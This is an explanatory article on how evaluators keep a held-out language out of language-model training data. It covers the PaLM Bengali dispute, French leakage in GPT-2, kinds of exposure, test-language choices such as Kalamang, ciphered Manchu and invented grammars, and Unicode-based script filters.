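# Keeping evaluation languages out of training data: script filters and hidden contamination

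## What it means for a model not to have seen a language

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web, and the model normally learns a language from the text in that language in the corpus. In some evaluations, researchers deliberately keep one language, the held-out language, out of the training data and then test what the model can do with it. The result means little if the language got in anyway, and no one can read a whole corpus to check. The phrase "never saw the language" is also vaguer than it sounds, as a public dispute over Bengali showed.

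### The Bengali claim

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* ran a segment on Google's AI. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, correspondent Scott Pelley said a Google program had adapted by itself to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, added that after a little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a language model Google had presented in 2022.

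Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM's own paper lists Bengali among the training languages. BuzzFeed News reported the share as 0.026% of the training data. That sounds like nothing until one converts it. Researchers measure a corpus in tokens, the units in which a model reads text; a token is a word or a piece of a word. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, put PaLM's corpus at 780 billion tokens, which gives

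0.00026 × 780,000,000,000 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens of Bengali.

The Daily Beast, citing the datasheet in the PaLM paper, gave a count of roughly 194 million tokens. Even at several tokens to the word, this is as much text as hundreds of novels. The count is slightly lower than 0.026% of the full corpus, probably because the percentage excludes source code, which makes up 5% of the corpus. Of the remaining 741 billion tokens, 0.026% is about 193 million.

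Fox News printed a smaller share, 0.006%, or about 47 million tokens. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), a paper mostly by Google researchers, gives the same share in its list of how much of PaLM's training data was in each test language. The larger figure is more likely right because it agrees with the datasheet's token count and fits better with what Briakou and colleagues found. The 2022 list gives Telugu more than three times the share of Bengali, but they counted more single-language passages in Bengali (826,933) than in Telugu (508,026). This is only a hint, since passages vary in length. Even the smaller figure means PaLM was trained on a great deal of Bengali. In written testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) said "This is simply not so" of the idea that a system could translate into Bengali without having seen any.

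Google's defence was that it had never said otherwise. Its spokesman Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions. A year before the broadcast, Pichai (2022), the company's chief executive, had made a narrower claim at Google's developer conference: "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." Parallel text is the same content in two or more languages, matched by document, sentence or word. The broadcast may have garbled Pichai's claim. His claim was also wrong, but because it was about parallel text, refuting it took different evidence. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, extracted 43,046 Bengali–English parallel texts from the corpus.

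### French in GPT-2

Unlike PaLM's developers, who had not tried to keep Bengali out, OpenAI's developers tried to keep French and every other foreign language out of the training data for GPT-2, their 2019 model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a corpus of about 40 gigabytes, collected from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with the non-English pages removed. They tested GPT-2 on translation anyway, showing it some English sentences, each with its French equivalent, then a new English sentence, and taking whatever it wrote next as the translation. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English.

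BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human reference translation. It finds what proportion of the machine's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four proportions, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the output is too short. For example, if the reference is "The fisherman repaired three nets before the rain" and the machine writes "The fisherman mended three nets before it rained", five of the eight words match, three of the seven pairs, one of the six triples and none of the five runs of four. The product is zero, so a good translation scores 0. Such cases matter less over a test of a thousand sentences, but BLEU still measures matching words and does not measure meaning.

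Low scores therefore need a baseline. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten real languages with a letter-substitution cipher, so that no model could have seen them, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate the disguised text without any help. It scored below 5 BLEU in every language, and those points came from things like copied names and punctuation. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough because the languages and the test differ. Still, GPT-2's 5 BLEU into French is weak evidence that it knew French, and Radford and colleagues note that swapping words one by one with an automatically built dictionary does slightly better. Its 11.5 BLEU from French into English is harder to explain without some knowledge of French, even allowing for all the words the two languages share.

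The result surprised the GPT-2 team, who ran a language detector over the corpus and found about 10 megabytes of French. That is some 500 times less than the French corpora then usual in research on translation without parallel text. It is 0.025% of the 40-gigabyte corpus, nearly the same as the share of Bengali in PaLM's data. Some of this French was on English pages that quote and explain it. The paper prints examples. In one, a man says the word "perfume" is somewhat better in French, as "parfum". In another, a news report quotes a politician in French and then translates the quotation. A filter that judges whole pages will keep these pages because they are in English. It is unknown how much of the 11.5 BLEU came from such passages, since the team did not train a version of GPT-2 without them.

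### Scripts, characters and tokenizers

French is hard to remove because it shares an alphabet with English. The GPT-2 team had to rely on language identification, which automatically classifies a text by language and usually gives a confidence score. Bengali is easier to remove because it uses a different script from English. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Han, and a script filter removes characters, lines or documents based on the script they are written in.

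Computers can identify a character's script because the Unicode standard gives every character a number, called its code point. Code points are written in base 16 after "U+", and most scripts occupy a few continuous ranges. *LAMB* (2026), which describes a model for Latin, counts a character as Latin-script if it falls in a short list of ranges. U+0041 to U+005A are the capitals A to Z, U+0061 to U+007A are the small letters, and further ranges hold accented and other additional letters. The main Bengali range is U+0980 to U+09FF. Checking these ranges takes little compute and classifies characters exactly, but it doesn't identify the language. The ranges in *LAMB* match English text as well as Latin. The Bengali range also matches Assamese, which uses the same script, and misses Bengali typed in Latin letters. Writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script is called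 romanization, and it is common in casual messages.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens for the model, using a vocabulary that its makers fix before training. It can handle a script that its vocabulary lacks if it works from bytes, the units in which computers store text, as GPT-2's tokenizer does. That tokenizer starts with the 256 possible bytes, whereas a vocabulary that began with every Unicode character would need more than 130,000 symbols. It then gives frequent sequences of bytes their own tokens, up to a total of 50,257, and can process any text in any script. *FLEXITOKENS* (2025) notes that a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian letter up to two and a Telugu character up to three, so a sentence in a script that the vocabulary covers poorly may break into many fragments. The model can still be tested on a held-out language, though a poor score may partly reflect this fragmentation.

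### Three kinds of exposure

The dispute over PaLM conflated two things that a model might have seen, and neither side raised a third. The fisherman example is used again here, as an item in an invented Bengali-to-English test. The model gets জেলেটি বৃষ্টির আগে তিনটি জাল মেরামত করল and should produce "The fisherman repaired three nets before the rain."

A model has had *language exposure* if its training data contains any text in the held-out language. A cricket report in Bengali counts, even if it contains no English and nothing about fishermen, and it can teach the model which endings nouns take and that the verb comes last. Pelley denied that the model had this kind of exposure.

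*Translation exposure* is the presence in training data of text in the held-out language next to its translation. A phrasebook page that pairs জাল with "net" would count, even if the test sentence appears nowhere in the data. Translation exposure always involves some language exposure, because the page itself contains some Bengali. But it can occur without any Bengali documents. A filter may remove every page in Bengali and leave English-language lessons that quote and translate Bengali phrases, much as happened with French in GPT-2. In his statement, Pichai denied only translation exposure.

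*Test-text exposure* is the presence of a test's content in training data, in any language. If somebody has posted the answers online in English or French, the corpus may contain the sentence about the fisherman and the nets without any Bengali text. Many tests supply a dictionary, and a model that knows no Bengali may be able to recall the whole memorised sentence after looking up only the words for "fisherman" and "nets". Without a dictionary, it could hardly connect the test item with that sentence.

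M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT researcher whom The Daily Beast quoted on the PaLM affair, said a model could also cope with Bengali by training on a language that overlaps with it, such as Assamese or Hindi. An exclusion that is perfect on all three counts can still leave that help in place, because the counts concern only the held-out language itself.

A claim that a model has not seen a language also depends on which training data it refers to. Pretraining usually comes before fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular task, and Mitchell warned the Senate that companies may say a model needed "no data" when they mean no fine-tuning data. Research papers also use "held out" to mean left out of the later training only. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) tests 22 languages that were kept out of its additional training of Google's Gemma model, and a footnote warns that Gemma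 may have met them in its original pretraining. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, qualifies the word "withheld" even for its fine-tuning data. That data had no dedicated examples in Tamil, Bengali, Korean or Arabic, but its general-purpose part still held 31 to 34 texts in each, about 40% as many as the full set's dedicated examples. Before any of this fine-tuning, the multilingual starting model already scored 76.7% on the four languages. Outsiders often cannot find out which languages a model has seen. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B model supports 201 languages and that the company has not disclosed which.

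### What the exclusion is for

How much exposure an evaluator must rule out depends on what the test is meant to measure. Research on how a model learns a new language, typically from a dictionary, example translations and grammar notes in the prompt, has the strictest requirements, because whatever the model already knew gets credited to the prompt. Bafna and colleagues built their ciphered languages partly because models have different amounts of prior ability in different rare languages, which confuses the results. Small amounts of parallel text also matter. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the parts of a grammar book of Kalamang, a language that earlier researchers had treated as unseen. Bafna and colleagues read its results as showing that most of the benefit came from the book's example translations and vocabulary. If a few pages of examples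 can help more than the grammar explanations around them, a few stray pages in the training corpus could also affect the results.

Translation is a demanding way to look for traces of a language. A minimal-pair test is gentler. It presents two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The nets are dry" and "The nets is dry", and checks which one the model finds more probable. The model does not have to write anything. The probability of a sentence of tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it:

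p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

A model with no exposure to the language should score close to chance, which is 50%, provided the pairs contain no cue that gives away the answer. A difference in length is one such cue, because every extra token makes the product of the token probabilities smaller.

Studies of transfer address a different question, whether a skill that a model acquired in one language works in another. In Pichai's demonstration, PaLM correctly answered a question in Bengali about popular pizza toppings in New York, a subject on which little Bengali text is likely to exist. The claim of transfer presupposes that PaLM had read Bengali. The rival explanation is translation exposure, which would have given the model a direct link between the two languages, and the 43,046 parallel texts mean that it cannot be ruled out. When the claim is that a purely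 English model can handle other languages, language exposure must be ruled out as well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, doubt that any model trained at scale is purely English.

Other evaluators only want to know whether a score reflects ability or memory. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built for Tamil, and assembling its corpus took up more of the project than training did. A Tamil test of such a model can allow Tamil in the training data, as long as the test's own questions and answers are not included. In one English example, about 15% of the news documents in a reading-comprehension test were already in GPT-2's corpus, and the model scored about 3 points better on those, on a 100-point scale. GPT-2's developers also found *The Jungle Book*, one of the books behind another test,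 in the corpus, so they reported results on a different portion of that test.

Inventing a language does not remove the problem entirely, because its rules may resemble those of a published puzzle. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) set models tasks in made-up languages and searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. One string turned up, in passages that seemed unrelated to the tasks. The paper concludes that direct recall is implausible, but acknowledges that such checks "cannot prove the absence of exposure".

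## Choosing the language to test: real, little-documented, enciphered or invented

An evaluator who needs a language that a model was not trained on has four options: remove a well-known language from the pretraining corpus, find a real language with hardly any text online, disguise a real language, or invent one. Removal requires training a new model, while the other three work with existing models. The choice also determines which kinds of exposure the evaluator still has to check for.

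### A widely written language with its own script

Georgian is a good language to remove. Several million people speak it, so natural texts and competent judges are easy to find, and few other languages use its alphabet. Unicode encodes that alphabet in three short ranges, of which U+10A0 to U+10FF is the main one. A rule that deletes text in those characters removes almost all ordinary Georgian prose and very little else. It also removes some text in Mingrelian and Svan, two small languages related to Georgian, but this doesn't harm the test. The evaluator can also train a second model on the same corpus with the Georgian left in. If the two models differ in nothing else, the gap between their scores measures how much the Georgian text improved performance.

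Thai is just as easy to delete (U+0E00 to U+0E7F), but its close relative Lao has a script of its own and would stay in the corpus. Thai writers also put no spaces between words, so a word-based score such as BLEU depends on how a program splits the text. Greek letters appear in formulas throughout science, so a strict filter for Greek would damage a lot of English mathematical writing.

Other languages, such as Chinese, are much worse choices. Chinese and Japanese share thousands of Han characters, and Unicode gives most of the shared characters a single code point. Deleting the main Han range, U+4E00 to U+9FFF, removes Chinese text but also deletes those characters from Japanese text. An evaluator could keep any document that also contains kana, the syllabic signs found only in Japanese, but the model would then learn from the Japanese text what many of the characters mean.

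People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Deleting Cyrillic text from the training data also removes Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and it leaves all the Latin-script Serbian, which differs little from Croatian or Bosnian.

Hindi is difficult to keep out of training data with a script filter because Urdu has nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but uses a different script. Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, so a filter on Devanagari removes Hindi, and also Marathi and Nepali, but leaves a large body of Urdu. A model trained on the remaining text would know most of Hindi grammar without being able to read Devanagari, and it is hard to say what a test of its "unseen" Hindi would measure.

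A suitable script is therefore used for only one sizeable language, and that language has no second script and no close relative written in a different script. It also helps if people seldom romanize the language. Georgian does well on all these criteria except the last, because people often romanize it in informal messages.

The main cost is the training run. Few evaluators can afford one at the scale of a commercial model, and a small model's results on Georgian may not hold for a large one. If the developers also build the tokenizer after removing Georgian, it will split each Georgian letter into three bytes, which may itself lower the score.

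### A real language with almost no web presence

Someone who can't train a model can look for a language with little text on the web. The best-known test of this kind is Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which Garrett Tanzer and colleagues released in 2023. It uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that the linguist Eline Visser described in a 500-page grammar. The model gets the grammar, a word list and about 375 translated sentences in its prompt, and must translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

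Researchers argue that models have seen little Kalamang because linguists documented it only recently and there is very little of it to read. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the Kalamang test for research on long prompts, describes the language as having "virtually no web presence". *SIEVE* (2026) describes the online material as "essentially a single grammar book", and prints no example questions because doing so could leak the test into training data.

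That precaution protects the questions, but text in Kalamang is already public. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) list more than 3,000 sentences with English translations, a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions, and a grammar with over 1,000 translated examples. This is tiny by web standards, but nearly all the Kalamang in these sources comes with an English translation, so a model trained on any Kalamang has probably been trained on translations too. The risk grows with time, since the training data of any model trained after the grammar came out may include it.

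Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated the example sentences and word pairs with their translations, about 18,000 words, from the explanations, about 81,000 words. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either part, or the whole book, and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction.

They scored the results with chrF++, which compares short runs of characters as well as words and so gives some credit for a nearly correct word. If P is the proportion of the model's runs that occur in the reference, and R the proportion of the reference's runs that occur in the model's output, then

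chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R),

which puts more weight on R, that is, on not leaving things out.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations added nothing to the examples for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attributed this to vocabulary. Across their prompts, the score rose with the number of the test's words that the prompt contained, and the explanations contain some Kalamang words. When they laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses, the difference shrank to 0.7 points. The explanations alone scored 12 to 15 points higher than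 an empty prompt, presumably because of the vocabulary they contain.

Adding MTOB's separate training set of about 400 sentence pairs to a prompt with the plain examples from the book raised Gemini's score from 26.6 to 33.4 for translation into Kalamang and from 33.1 to 38.5 for translation into English. The model would probably learn less from processing these pairs once in training than from having them directly available in its prompt. But they total only about 5,000 words, which nobody would notice in a pretraining corpus.

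The same study shows why a language the model already knows is unsuitable for testing. In Nepali, Gemini scored 42.5 with no material and 42.6 with an entire grammar book, so researchers testing Nepali alone could hardly have distinguished useful material from useless material.

However, almost nobody can check the answers in a little-documented language. MTOB's human comparison came from a person who did not speak Kalamang and studied the same materials as the models. Aycock and colleagues object that this person may have learned from the test items, and that Google's Gemini team later had the same non-fluent person grade their own translations alongside the model's. Aycock and colleagues gave up on human grading because they could not recruit proficient speakers. The original test sets also had only 50 short sentences each.

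A test can spread the risk over many languages. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2025) takes 894 questions on 75 languages, most of which have very little text available, from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Because the questions cover so many languages and each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, one leaked grammar would do little damage. However, the contest publishes its problems and solutions, so the test itself is more likely to appear in training data.

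### A real language in disguise

A cipher can make a better-documented language usable. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with Manchu in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*. Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty and is now close to extinction, but generations of scholars have produced dictionaries, grammars and translations of it. Pei and colleagues also collected 42,240 Manchu sentences from websites, so language models had very likely been trained on some of them. Manchu has its own script, but all the text they used was in Latin transliteration, so a filter on Manchu characters would have missed every line.

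To separate what the models had learned in training from what they inferred from the material supplied, the team enciphered the Manchu in the test sentences, dictionary entries and example translations, and left the English unchanged. They replaced each vowel with the next one in the series a, e, i, o, u, and each consonant with the next consonant in the alphabet, so *amban* became *encep*. A model could still look up every word, but Manchu spellings learned in training no longer matched the text.

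OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.84 BLEU and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 12.35 when translating undisguised Manchu into English with dictionary entries and ten similar example sentences in the prompt. The paper charts the enciphered scores and describes them as slightly lower for every model and noticeably lower for DeepSeek-V3. Pei and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3's training data contained more Manchu because it included a great deal of Chinese text. They conclude that the models had some prior knowledge of Manchu but relied mainly on the prompt. Their results also agree with the Kalamang study. Dictionary entries raised GPT-4o's score from 3.10 to 7.40 BLEU and the examples raised it further, but extracts from a grammar raised it only from 8.84 to 8.90 at best.

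This cipher has weaknesses that a new test could avoid. It shifts every letter by one, which a capable model might recognise and undo, especially if the paper describing it is in the training data. It also leaves the English translations unchanged. Of the 337 test sentences, 267 come from a soldier's diary published in English in 2007, and a model trained on that book might recognise a passage from a few looked-up words. The cipher also hides Manchu's resemblance to related languages. Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers, is nearly identical to Manchu in writing, so some of the points lost under the cipher may reflect knowledge of Xibe.

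In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed their disguises more carefully. They wrote a separate set of replacement rules for each of 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, because careless substitution can make a puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. A disguise can swap one of these vowel pairs for another, but splitting the pairs destroys the pattern the solver has to find. The team also treated combinations like English *sh* as single units, left loanwords and personal names unchanged, and removed the names of the languages. They drew up to six random disguises per puzzle, which gave 6,995 question parts including the originals, and they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

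The best models got about 59% on the original puzzles. On the disguised ones, the top score was 48%, by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Remembered answers can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell on puzzles from the 2025 contest, which were still unpublished at the time and so couldn't have been in the training data. One remaining explanation is that the models drew on knowledge of the languages when solving the original puzzles.

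### Does disguise make the task harder in other ways?

The rival explanation is that odd spelling is itself hard for a model to process. A cipher replaces frequent strings, which tend to have their own tokens, with rare ones. The Manchu cipher would turn "fisherman" into "gotjisnep", which most tokenizers would probably split into more tokens. A model might therefore do worse on enciphered text even if it had never known the language.

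Khouja and colleagues tested the objection on people by giving 172 participants either an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. Performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. The best model score fell by 11 points, or about 19% of its original value. If unfamiliar spelling affected models as much as people, it would explain about a third of that drop, or half if the 5.7% means percentage points. But people don't read in tokens, so we can infer little about tokenization from the human result.

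Khouja and colleagues also found larger drops in languages with more text online. This is consistent with models drawing on prior knowledge, but also with the tokenization account, since a tokenizer's vocabulary covers those languages best and a cipher therefore disrupts their tokenization more.

Better evidence comes from puzzles with the essential information removed, so that reasoning alone could not solve them. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling and 2% in disguise. In one case it produced the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales" even though nothing in the prompt would have let it work out the answer. It must have known the Welsh already, so disguise does stop the model from using prior knowledge. It is still unclear how much of the 11-point drop this explains.

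An evaluator could estimate how much prior knowledge contributed to a model's score on a real language by applying the same kind of cipher to a language the model can't know, such as an invented one. Any drop in score on the invented language is due to the changed spelling alone. Subtracting that drop from the drop on the real language gives the estimate, provided that the two tests are about equally hard and the cipher increases the token counts of both texts by about the same proportion.

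### An invented language generated from rules

A language that did not exist when a model was trained cannot have been in its corpus. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, generate such languages in pairs. A synchronous context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which builds the same phrase in two languages at once. The following rules come from one of their prompts, with simpler labels:

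- Sentence → ⟨Subject VerbPhrase, VerbPhrase Subject⟩
- VerbPhrase → ⟨Verb Object, Object Verb⟩
- Verb → ⟨rofxew, tuvrol⟩
- Name → ⟨sirlob, zatpuj⟩
- Name → ⟨livhuj, vacfaq⟩

The left half of each pair belongs to the source language and the right half to the target. In the source sentence *sirlob rofxew livhuj*, *sirlob* is the subject and *livhuj* the object. The target language puts the object before the verb and the subject last, so the translation is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. The model receives the full grammar and the sentence, but no example translations. Because the grammar also generates the right answer, Petty and colleagues can count exact matches instead of relying on overlap scores.

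They call the freshly generated vocabulary a guarantee against contamination, and it does guarantee against language exposure and translation exposure. A random string can coincide with a real word, as *bob* does in one of their sentences, but knowing the real word doesn't help. Test-text exposure could arise later if a model trains on the published grammars and answers. Generating new ones would fix this and takes almost no effort.

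GPT-5 translated 96.7% of sentences perfectly when the grammar had 57 rules, 91.2% with 837 rules, 75.0% with 4,037 and 48.7% with 8,037. The smaller GPT-5-mini fell from 97.5% to 1.3% over the same range. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5's score also fell as sentences got longer, from 95.0% at about five words to 73.4% at about 36.

"Grammar size" is a slightly misleading name for what changed, because the larger grammars appear to add only words. In the 57-rule grammar that the paper prints, 26 rules arrange phrases and 31 supply words. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a model can find the right entries in an increasingly long dictionary. Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence, against Aycock and colleagues, that models can translate from a description without parallel examples. Both findings can be right, because the experiments differ. The description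 that Petty and colleagues used includes a complete bilingual word list and states its grammar as formal rules, while the prose explanations in the Kalamang book do neither. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In another experiment they kept the source language in Latin letters and changed the script of the target. These are GPT-5's exact-match scores:

| Target script | 46 rules | 4,026 rules | 8,026 rules |
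|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 99.2% | 54.6% | 20.8% |
| Latin with diacritics | 98.3% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| Cyrillic | 98.3% | 43.8% | 15.0% |
| Hebrew | 99.6% | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| Hebrew with vowel points | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Petty and colleagues conclude that scripts which are rarer in training data make translation harder. The effect is clear in GPT-5-mini, which scored 80.0% in Latin script and 40.8% in Hebrew script with 826 rules. The smaller differences for GPT-5 are harder to interpret, because with about 8,000 rules, Latin script and the same word orders, it scored 49% in one experiment and 21% in another. If scores can differ that much between two sets of generated grammars, a gap of a few points between scripts may not be caused by the scripts.

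GPT-5 failed every sentence in pointed Hebrew even with 46 rules, which is odd because its chrF++ score was close to 50, so it was getting a good part of each sentence right. The paper attributes the failure to unfamiliar character sequences. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because Unicode allows the same vowel points to be stored in more than one order. Anyone testing a script with combining marks should convert both texts to a standard order before comparing them.

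These results come closest to measuring how much an unfamiliar script lowers a model's performance when the model has no prior knowledge of the language to lose, and for GPT-5-mini the drop was large. The drop is probably smaller for the disguised Olympiad puzzles, which mostly don't change the script. For a removed language like Georgian, the results are a reason to prefer tests in which the model reads the language over tests in which it writes it, because Petty and colleagues found the losses when models had to write the unfamiliar script.

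Invented languages also help interpret the Kalamang scores. Google's small Gemma 3 1B model did not get a single sentence right in an invented language, but it still scored about 10 chrF++ in Latin script, just from overlapping letters. Gemini scored 11.0 when translating into Kalamang without any reference material, which is hardly better. The comparison is rough, but it supports the claim that Gemini knew next to no Kalamang.

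An invented language lacks most of what makes translation difficult. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their test involves little ambiguity, no prepositional phrases and no choices that depend on context, and that every word has a fixed counterpart. They regard their scores as an upper bound on one component of translation, the ability to apply clear rules.

When both languages consist of made-up words that refer to nothing, a model also can't use meaning to choose between readings, as it can when translating a real language into English. For example, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) note in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". They also used randomly generated languages, to test a theory of translation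 without parallel text, and likewise said that these were not meant to capture natural language accurately.

### Which option suits which test

Researchers can combine these options. For instance, enciphering Kalamang would remove much of the worry about its published grammar. Running the same test on an invented language would show how much of the result depends on the writing.

| Option | What it secures | What can still get through | Main cost | Best suited to |
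|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a language with its own script | Control over all three kinds of exposure, as far as the filters work | Romanized text, quotations, related languages, translated copies of the test | Training a model from scratch | Measuring what exposure to a language is worth, or whether skills transfer to it |
| Use a little-documented language | Low language exposure, for now | Published grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences | Few speakers to check answers, small tests | Learning a real language from a book |
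| Disguise a real language | Little use of remembered words and spellings | A cipher the model can undo, memory of the English side | Extra difficulty from odd spelling | Separating prior knowledge from reasoning in existing models |
| Invent a language | No language or translation exposure at the start | Published test items, in later models | Loss of ambiguity, context and meaning | Following explicit rules, or checking the cost of a disguise |

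## Filtering by script: character rules, thresholds and what they cost

To remove a language like Georgian from a pretraining corpus, an evaluator needs a program that normalizes each document's text, looks up the script of every character, counts the characters in each script, compares the count with a threshold, and then removes text or leaves the document unchanged. The code is short, but a small choice at any step can leave much of the language in or remove a lot of other text.

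### From characters to a decision

Normalization comes first because Unicode often has more than one way to store the same text. The ō in "Tōkyō" can be one character (U+014D) or an ordinary o plus a separate character for the bar (U+0304). The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends a standard form, NFC, for general text, and NFC turns both versions of ō into the single character. A filter that skips this step and accepts only a list of Latin code points may count the separate bar as foreign.

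Another form, NFKC, also replaces characters that are variants of other characters, which can reveal hidden text. Japanese has a single character, ㍻ (U+337B), for the name of the Heisei era. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) lists it among the symbols that have no script of their own, so a filter for Han characters would miss it. NFKC expands it into the Han characters 平成. But NFKC can also cause false positives. The micro sign in "5 µm" has no script of its own either, according to Compart's *Unicode Character “µ” (U+00B5)*, and NFKC turns it into the Greek letter mu. NFKC also loses information, for example by turning x² into x2. A developer can avoid the loss by counting characters in an NFKC copy and training the model on the NFC text.

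The program then looks up each character's script in a file published by the Unicode Consortium, which gives every code point one value, such as Latin, Georgian or Han. This is more reliable than identifying a script by a range of code points. The range that Unicode names "Basic Latin", for example, includes the left square bracket, which can occur in text of any script (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2023, *GlotScript*). Some scripts, such as Georgian and Han, also occupy several ranges, so a single range covers only part of them. The file changes between versions, so anyone who wants their filtering to be reproducible should record which version they used.

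Kargaran and colleagues wrote a tool that does the lookup for 161 scripts and reports what percentage of a text is in each. It processed a million sentences of 100 characters in 81 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, a corpus of a trillion characters would take about 225 hours on one core, or a little over two hours on 100 cores.

The filter has to scan the whole corpus, including text labeled as other languages. Kargaran and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences per language from mC4, a web corpus that relies on automatic language identification. In the Welsh sample, 603 sentences were mainly in Greek letters, and inspection showed that this text was modern Greek. A developer who excluded only the Greek section of mC4 to hold out Greek would still have trained the model on Greek text from the Welsh section.

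Digits, spaces and most punctuation marks occur in text of every script, so Unicode gives them the value Common. Accents and other marks that attach to a letter mostly have the value Inherited, so they take that letter's script. A filter that treated these characters as foreign would drop nearly every document. However, Common also includes characters that only a few scripts use. The lengthening mark ー is Common because katakana and hiragana share it, so a program that deletes all katakana from コーヒー, the Japanese word for coffee, leaves ーー. Another Unicode file, Script_Extensions, lists the scripts that use each such character, and a filter based on it would remove the whole word.

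Some letters belong to one script but often appear in text unrelated to the languages written in it. A Greek letter in an English formula is still classified as Greek, because the Unicode Consortium does not count such occasional use as regular use in another script. A filter for Greek can avoid most of these false alarms by counting only runs of two or more Greek letters, which still catches almost all Greek words. Even Georgian has this problem on a small scale, because its letter ლ is used as a hand in the emoticon ლ(ಠ_ಠლ), whose eyes are letters of Kannada, a script of southern India.

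The count also needs a denominator. Suppose a developer wants to remove Japanese from an English corpus that contains this line:

Tokyo (東京, Tōkyō) is the capital of Japan

A line with 29 Latin letters, two Han characters and ten shared characters (spaces, brackets and a comma) is 6.5% Han (2/31) if the filter counts only characters that belong to a script, and 4.9% Han (2/41) if it counts all characters. With a 5% threshold, the filter would remove the line under the first count and keep it under the second. Leaving out the shared characters is better, because counting them lets a page full of numbers contain more of the held-out language before it reaches the threshold.

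A percentage threshold can let through a lot of text in a long document. At 0.1%, a document of 100,000 characters may contain 100 characters of the held-out script, which is enough for a sentence or two, and at 1% it may contain 1,000. Bengali made up about 0.026% of PaLM's training data, so a filter that allowed 0.1% in every document could in principle leave in a larger share of Bengali than PaLM had. The threshold for the held-out language's script should therefore be zero, with exceptions only for known false alarms, while percentages are good enough for scripts that don't matter to the test.

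### Deleting characters, lines or documents

Once the program has found the two Han characters in the Tokyo line, it can delete just those characters. The model then trains on "Tokyo (, Tōkyō) is the capital of Japan", which still pairs the Japanese name in Latin letters with its English equivalent and an explanation of what it refers to. This is translation exposure, because romanized Japanese is still Japanese. If a lesson page gives each phrase in Japanese script, in romanization and in English, deleting the Japanese script would leave a complete romanized phrasebook.

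Researchers who delete characters generally want a tidy corpus in one language. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), a collection of machine-generated children's stories in 17 Indian languages, removed stray English by deleting every character outside the Unicode ranges of the story's language, except punctuation. *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (2024) and *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) both describe using search patterns to remove non-English characters and words from English training data. Deletion may be adequate for these purposes, but it would not support a claim that a model had never seen a language.

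If the program drops the whole line, it also removes the romanized name. But it keeps the neighbouring lines, and if the next one is "The name means 'eastern capital'", the model can still learn something about Japanese. A line of web text may be a heading, a paragraph, or an entire article that has lost its line breaks.

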